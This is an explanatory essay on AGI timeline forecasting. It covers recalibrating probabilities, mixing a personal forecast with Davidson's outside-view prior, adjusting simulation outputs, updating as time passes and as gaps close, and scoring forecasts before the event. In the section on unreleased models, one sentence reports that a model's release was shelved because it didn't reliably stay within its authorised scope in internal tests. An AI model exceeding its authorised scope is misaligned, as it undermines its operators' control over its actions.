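A slope $\gamma$ below 1 corrects for overconfidence by pulling every probability towards 50%, and a slope above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%. The other parameter, $\delta$, moves all the probabilities up or down. The analyst picks the values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ that make the known outcomes of past forecasts most likely.

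Suppose Khoja's record gave a slope of 0.6 and a $\delta$ of 1. His 80% would become 70%, because the slope would reduce its log odds from 1.39 to 0.83. His 50% wouldn't change, because its log odds are zero, so only $\delta$ can move a median. With the same slope and a $\delta$ of two-thirds, his 50% would become 40% and his 80% would become 60%.

Khoja's two probabilities can't supply these values, since neither date has passed, and values estimated from other people's forecasts could shift Khoja's probabilities in the wrong direction. The finance executives whose 80% ranges contained the true value only 36% of the time needed to be less confident. But according to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, people also tend to overestimate rare events, underestimate very likely ones and avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, which calls for a slope above 1. *Robust Recalibration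 of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* cites evidence that a slope-only correction improved the combined forecasts of groups predicting geopolitical events. A slope of 1.5 would raise Khoja's 80% to 89%. The analyst therefore needs resolved forecasts by the same person, preferably on similar questions.

A forecaster also needs quite a lot of past forecasts to recalibrate new ones. According to *BRcal* (2024), which describes software for this kind of recalibration, one test of calibration works reasonably well with as few as 30 forecasts, but 30 are often too few to show whether a forecaster is miscalibrated. If she says 80% thirty times and 21 of the events happen, she looks overconfident, yet a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 21 or fewer happen 13% of the time. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) extends the method to whole distributions and finds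 that confidence in the improvement grows with the square root of the number of past forecasts, so doubling that confidence takes four times as many.

Each person's correction can be estimated with less data by drawing partly on the rest of the group. Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, report a 28.2% improvement in the average Brier score from a model of this type. It would help correct Khoja's forecasts only if the others in the group made similar mistakes about similar questions.

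Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecast informative. Guthrie and Franck point out that home teams won 53% of the hockey games in one season, so someone who said 53% before every game would have been well calibrated. But their Brier score would have been 0.249, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Recalibration can't add knowledge that the forecaster lacks, which may be why combining forecasts often works better. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) tested both methods on forecasts by language models, and the best pair of models beat the best recalibrated model in most of its 16 comparisons.

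### Mixing in an outside view

A forecaster without a scored record can still combine her estimate with an outside view. If she gives her own distribution a weight of $w$, the mixture is

$$F(t) = w\,F_{\text{inside}}(t) + (1-w)\,F_{\text{outside}}(t).$$

Suppose an outside view puts the probability of AGI at 10% by the end of 2028 and 15% by the end of 2030. If Khoja's forecast gets a weight of 0.7 and the outside view gets 0.3, the combined probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38% by the end of 2028 and 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 15% ≈ 60% by the end of 2030. The median moves from the end of 2028 to late 2029.

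The late quantiles move far more than the median. Even if Khoja's curve had reached 100%, the mixture couldn't reach 80% until the outside view's probability reached a third, which could take many decades. Anyone who mixes forecasts this way should check that they believe the tail as well as the new median.

An outside view for AGI could come from the method of counting failed attempts that gave a low rate for the memory breakthrough. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies it to AGI by imagining someone who went into isolation in 1956 and since then has learned only how much effort goes into AI research and that AGI hasn't arrived. His general formula for the chance that the next attempt succeeds, after $n$ failures, is

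$$\frac{1}{N + n/v},$$

where $1/N$ is the chance for the first attempt, and $v$, the number of "virtual successes", controls how fast failures lower the estimate. With ten virtual successes, a hundred failures lower a chance of 1 in 100 only to 1 in 110. Davidson mostly uses one, which lowers it to 1 in 200. In that case the chance of success within the next $m$ attempts is $m/(N+n+m-1)$.

His central value for $N$ is 300. With one attempt per year and 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/379, or 4%. With the same inputs but 70 failures, the chance is 0.5% by the end of 2028 and 1% by the end of 2030.

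Davidson gets higher figures when he counts effort instead of years. He estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 if each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers counts as an attempt, and 15% if each 1% increase in the computation behind the largest AI system does. Both quantities have grown quickly, so recent years contain many attempts. His combined estimate is 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) reports that his combined distribution gives about a 6% chance of AGI before 2030 and 20% before 2100.

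The illustrative 10% and 15% are therefore high compared with Davidson's numbers, but this hardly affects the mixture. Replacing them with 0.5% and 1% lowers the results from 38% and 60% to 35% and 56%. Keeping the 10% and 15% but cutting the weight on Khoja's forecast from 0.7 to 0.5 lowers the results to 30% and 47%, so the weight deserves more of the forecaster's time than the details of the outside view.

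### Objections to Davidson's method

Seventy years of failure have lowered Davidson's annual chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, so his estimate is low almost entirely because he gave the first attempt a low chance. He bases that first-attempt chance on comparisons, such as one with 11 ambitious technologies that took a median of 75 years to complete, and he calls all these arguments fairly weak. He thinks values from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 are reasonable, which give a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036 if each year counts as one attempt.

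One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* rejects the idea altogether, arguing that there was no clear-cut first attempt, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson answers that nobody has to take the attempts literally, since the formula also describes a long-tailed distribution over the total effort AGI requires. The mathematics holds under that reading, but someone still has to choose $N$.

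Assuming a constant chance of success per attempt distorts the forecast less than one might expect. Davidson also built a model in which several steps must succeed in order. Its estimates were much lower at first, but after a few decades they were within a factor of two of the constant-chance model's, because by then any number of the steps might already be complete.

More seriously, the method ignores how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were far from AGI. By late 2026 the omission probably makes them too low, because the formula treats the years in which the AGI Score rose from 27% to 57% like any other years without AGI.

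Davidson meant his distribution as a starting point for people to update with such evidence. Averaging it with Khoja's forecast instead gives 30% of the weight to a distribution that ignores everything anyone has learned about the gaps. That weight makes sense for a forecaster who thinks there's about a 30% chance that studying the gaps tells her nothing about dates, but it doesn't make much sense as a routine way to show modesty. Davidson also defines AGI as able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost, so his dates should be somewhat later than dates for Khoja's threshold.

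### Adjusting the output of a model

People who build simulations rarely adopt the output unchanged. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic published their models' dates for the superhuman coder alongside "all-things-considered" dates. Lifland's median moved from December 2028 to 2030, Jurkovic's from 2027 to 2028, and FutureSearch's from 2032 to 2033.

Lifland wanted to allow for unknown problems with the model, and some did turn up. Correcting the coding error alone would move his original median by about nine months, to September 2029, and the revised model of May 2025 gave March 2030. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had made the adjustment, and that 2030 now looked more accurate than the model's date.

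However, no outcome had confirmed either date, so he was comparing an old forecast with a newer one. By November he and his colleagues thought the Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs research skills as well as coding, would likely arrive in 2027. If they were right, the adjustment moved his date in the wrong direction, even though his suspicions about the model were correct. Errors that make a date too early can be offset by others that make it too late, which makes them harder to notice.

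Halstead's change in August 2026 was to the spread. The AI Futures Model gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Taking "nearly 90%" as 90%, the model implied a 67% chance of arrival in the second period if it hadn't happened in the first, and Halstead's figures imply 50%. He would have got the same result by giving the model a weight of 0.8 and mixing in an outside view of 20% and 40%:

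$$0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 60\%, \qquad 0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 80\%.$$

Written like this, the adjustment becomes something a critic can argue with, for example by asking why the outside view should be 20%.

Such a change is a correction rather than a preference if the forecaster can name an error and explain its likely size and direction. Kokotajlo's adjustment comes closest to meeting this standard. He estimated that AI progress was going at about 75% of the pace in AI 2027, calculated that at this pace the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and moved his median one month earlier. Readers can check the pace, although the size of the move was still a judgement. Halstead listed considerations on both sides, but readers can't derive the ten-percentage-point adjustment from them. A forthcoming test suggested that AI's judgement about research was already at expert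 level, which favoured earlier dates, while unreliable or misaligned AI might slow coding down.

Part of an adjustment may also change the conditions of the forecast rather than correct an error in the model. The April 2025 dates took account of geopolitics and the economy, whereas the models assumed that nothing of that sort would interfere. A forecaster who always publishes both the model's date and her adjusted date will eventually learn whether her adjustments help.

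### What the passage of time does

A forecast also needs updating when nothing has gone wrong with it. If AGI hasn't arrived by time $s$, the chance that it arrives by a later time $t$ becomes

$$P(T \le t \mid T > s) = \frac{F(t) - F(s)}{1 - F(s)}.$$

Suppose no public model has reached Khoja's threshold by early December 2026, a little over 1.1 years after he published his forecast. The lognormal curve through his two dates gave a 3.5% chance of arrival by then, and the Weibull curve gave 10.7%. Under the lognormal curve, his 50% for the end of 2028 falls to (0.5 − 0.035)/(1 − 0.035), or 48%.

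| Curve | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 48% | 79% | January 2029 |
| Weibull | 44% | 78% | April 2029 |

After a little over 13 months without AGI, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2028 is therefore two to six percentage points lower, and the chance for the end of 2030 is only one or two points lower. The changes are small because few people expected AGI in those months. Khoja repeated his original 50% and 80% in his later note, which implies that other evidence had offset the decrease, though he may simply not have recalculated.

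### What one gap can do

News about a single gap can move the forecast much further. Suppose Khoja's 50% is the product of a 62.5% chance that the memory-storage gap closes by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance that all the other gaps do, with the two treated as independent. If a company releases a model in spring 2027 that learns continually and passes the memory-storage tests, the 62.5% becomes 100%, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 rises from 50% to 80%.

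It should probably rise somewhat more, since an early breakthrough also suggests that AI progress is fast. Suppose the forecaster had put 80% on fast progress and 20% on slow progress, with these chances of closing the gaps by the end of 2028:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Memory storage | 67% | 25% |
| All other gaps | 90% | 40% |

Her overall chance of AGI is again 50%. The memory breakthrough raises her probability of fast progress from 80% to 91% and her probability that the other gaps close in time from 80% to 86%. Since only those gaps remain, her chance of AGI is now also 86%.

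The forecast should also change if an expected breakthrough doesn't happen. In the independent case, a constant rate of 0.31 breakthroughs a year gives the 62.5%. At that rate, if memory storage is still unsolved at the end of 2027, the chance of solving it in 2028 is only 26%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is at most 0.8 × 26%, or 21%. Someone who knew only that AGI hadn't arrived would still say 33%, using the lognormal. Applying both updates would count the same evidence twice, because an open gap already implies that AGI hasn't arrived.

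Most news will be less clear than a passed test. Suppose a company announces a promising method, and the forecaster thinks such an announcement is four times as likely if memory storage will be solved by the end of 2028 as if it won't. She multiplies her odds by four, from 1.67 to 6.67, which raises her probability for memory from 62.5% to 87% and her probability of AGI from 50% to 70%. Fully closing a gap that she already thought 95% likely to close would raise her probability of AGI only from 50% to 53%.

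### Models that companies don't release

Khoja's forecast counts only public releases, but companies sometimes hold models back. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. There's no sign that this model would have scored above the 95% threshold, but companies may have more reasons to hold models back as scores get closer to it.

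It's therefore better to forecast capability first and add the release as a separate step. Suppose the date when a company first has a model above the threshold follows Khoja's lognormal, with its median at the end of 2028. A one-month delay before release lowers the chance of a public model by the end of 2028 from 50% to 48%, and a six-month delay lowers it to 38%. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic gave an 80% interval of one week to six months for how far internal models were ahead of public ones. If there's also a 15% chance that no company releases a qualifying model in time, the chance with a one-month delay falls to 0.85 × 48%, or 41%.

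If Khoja's 50% already includes a 15% chance that a company will withhold the model, he must put about 59% on a company having it early enough to release in 2028. His forecast could then fail because the company withheld the model, even if he was right about the technology.

A second company might release its own model when the first one won't. If two companies each had an independent 30% chance of holding back, there would be only a 9% chance that both did. But similar dangers or a government order could easily stop both.

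Withholding also makes the absence of a public model in December 2026 weaker evidence about what companies have internally, so the capability forecast should fall by less than the release forecast. Outsiders can score a capability forecast only if someone they trust tests the internal model, so the forecaster has to say in advance whose test results will count.

### Scoring the dates before the event

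A forecaster doesn't have to wait for AGI to get a score. One method turns the distribution into a question for each year: will AGI have arrived by 31 December? Each question gets a Brier score when the year ends. The log score instead uses the probability that the forecaster gave to everything observed so far. With no arrival by time $t$, the penalty is

$$-\ln\left(1 - F(t)\right),$$

and if AGI arrives in year $y$, it is $-\ln\left(F(y) - F(y-1)\right)$. Lower is better for both scores, and both give a forecaster the best result on average if she reports what she believes.

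The next table compares Khoja's lognormal (4%, 26% and 50% by the ends of 2026, 2027 and 2028) with an outside view (4%, 7% and 10%) and the 70/30 mixture of the two. The Brier scores are averages over the three years.

| Forecast | Brier, no AGI by end of 2028 | Brier, AGI in 2028 | Log, no AGI by end of 2028 | Log, AGI in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoja's lognormal | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.69 | 1.42 |
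| Outside view | 0.006 | 0.272 | 0.11 | 3.51 |
| Mixture | 0.062 | 0.142 | 0.48 | 1.72 |

Until AGI arrives, whoever gives the latest dates always has the best score. A sceptic could lead for years and then lose everything in one, so an early lead deserves only modest credit. The log score shows how much. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the outside view will have given that result a probability of 90% and Khoja 50%, a ratio of 1.8. Someone who began with a weight of 0.7 on Khoja's forecast should then lower it to

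$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.56.$$

If AGI arrives during 2028, the ratio is about 8 in Khoja's favour.

None of this works with only two dates. At the end of 2026 a scorer would have to guess whether Khoja's forecast for that year was 4%, as the lognormal implies, or 12%, as the Weibull does. To let others score and update a forecast, its author should publish:

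- A probability for the end of each year, with separate figures for "later" and "never".
- The exact threshold, the rules on external tools, and who will grade the models.
- Separate dates for capability and public release.
- Any conditions, and whether the forecast becomes void if one of them fails.
- The model's raw output next to the adjusted forecast, with every earlier version still available.
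- Yearly probabilities for each gap.

The gap probabilities could be checked soonest. With seven gaps, a forecaster would get seven outcomes at the end of every year, or 28 after four years. The outcomes wouldn't be independent, since a gap that stays open one year is likely to stay open the next, and a year of fast progress could close several at once. But the probabilities would come from the same person and concern the same abilities as her AGI forecast, which recalibration requires.
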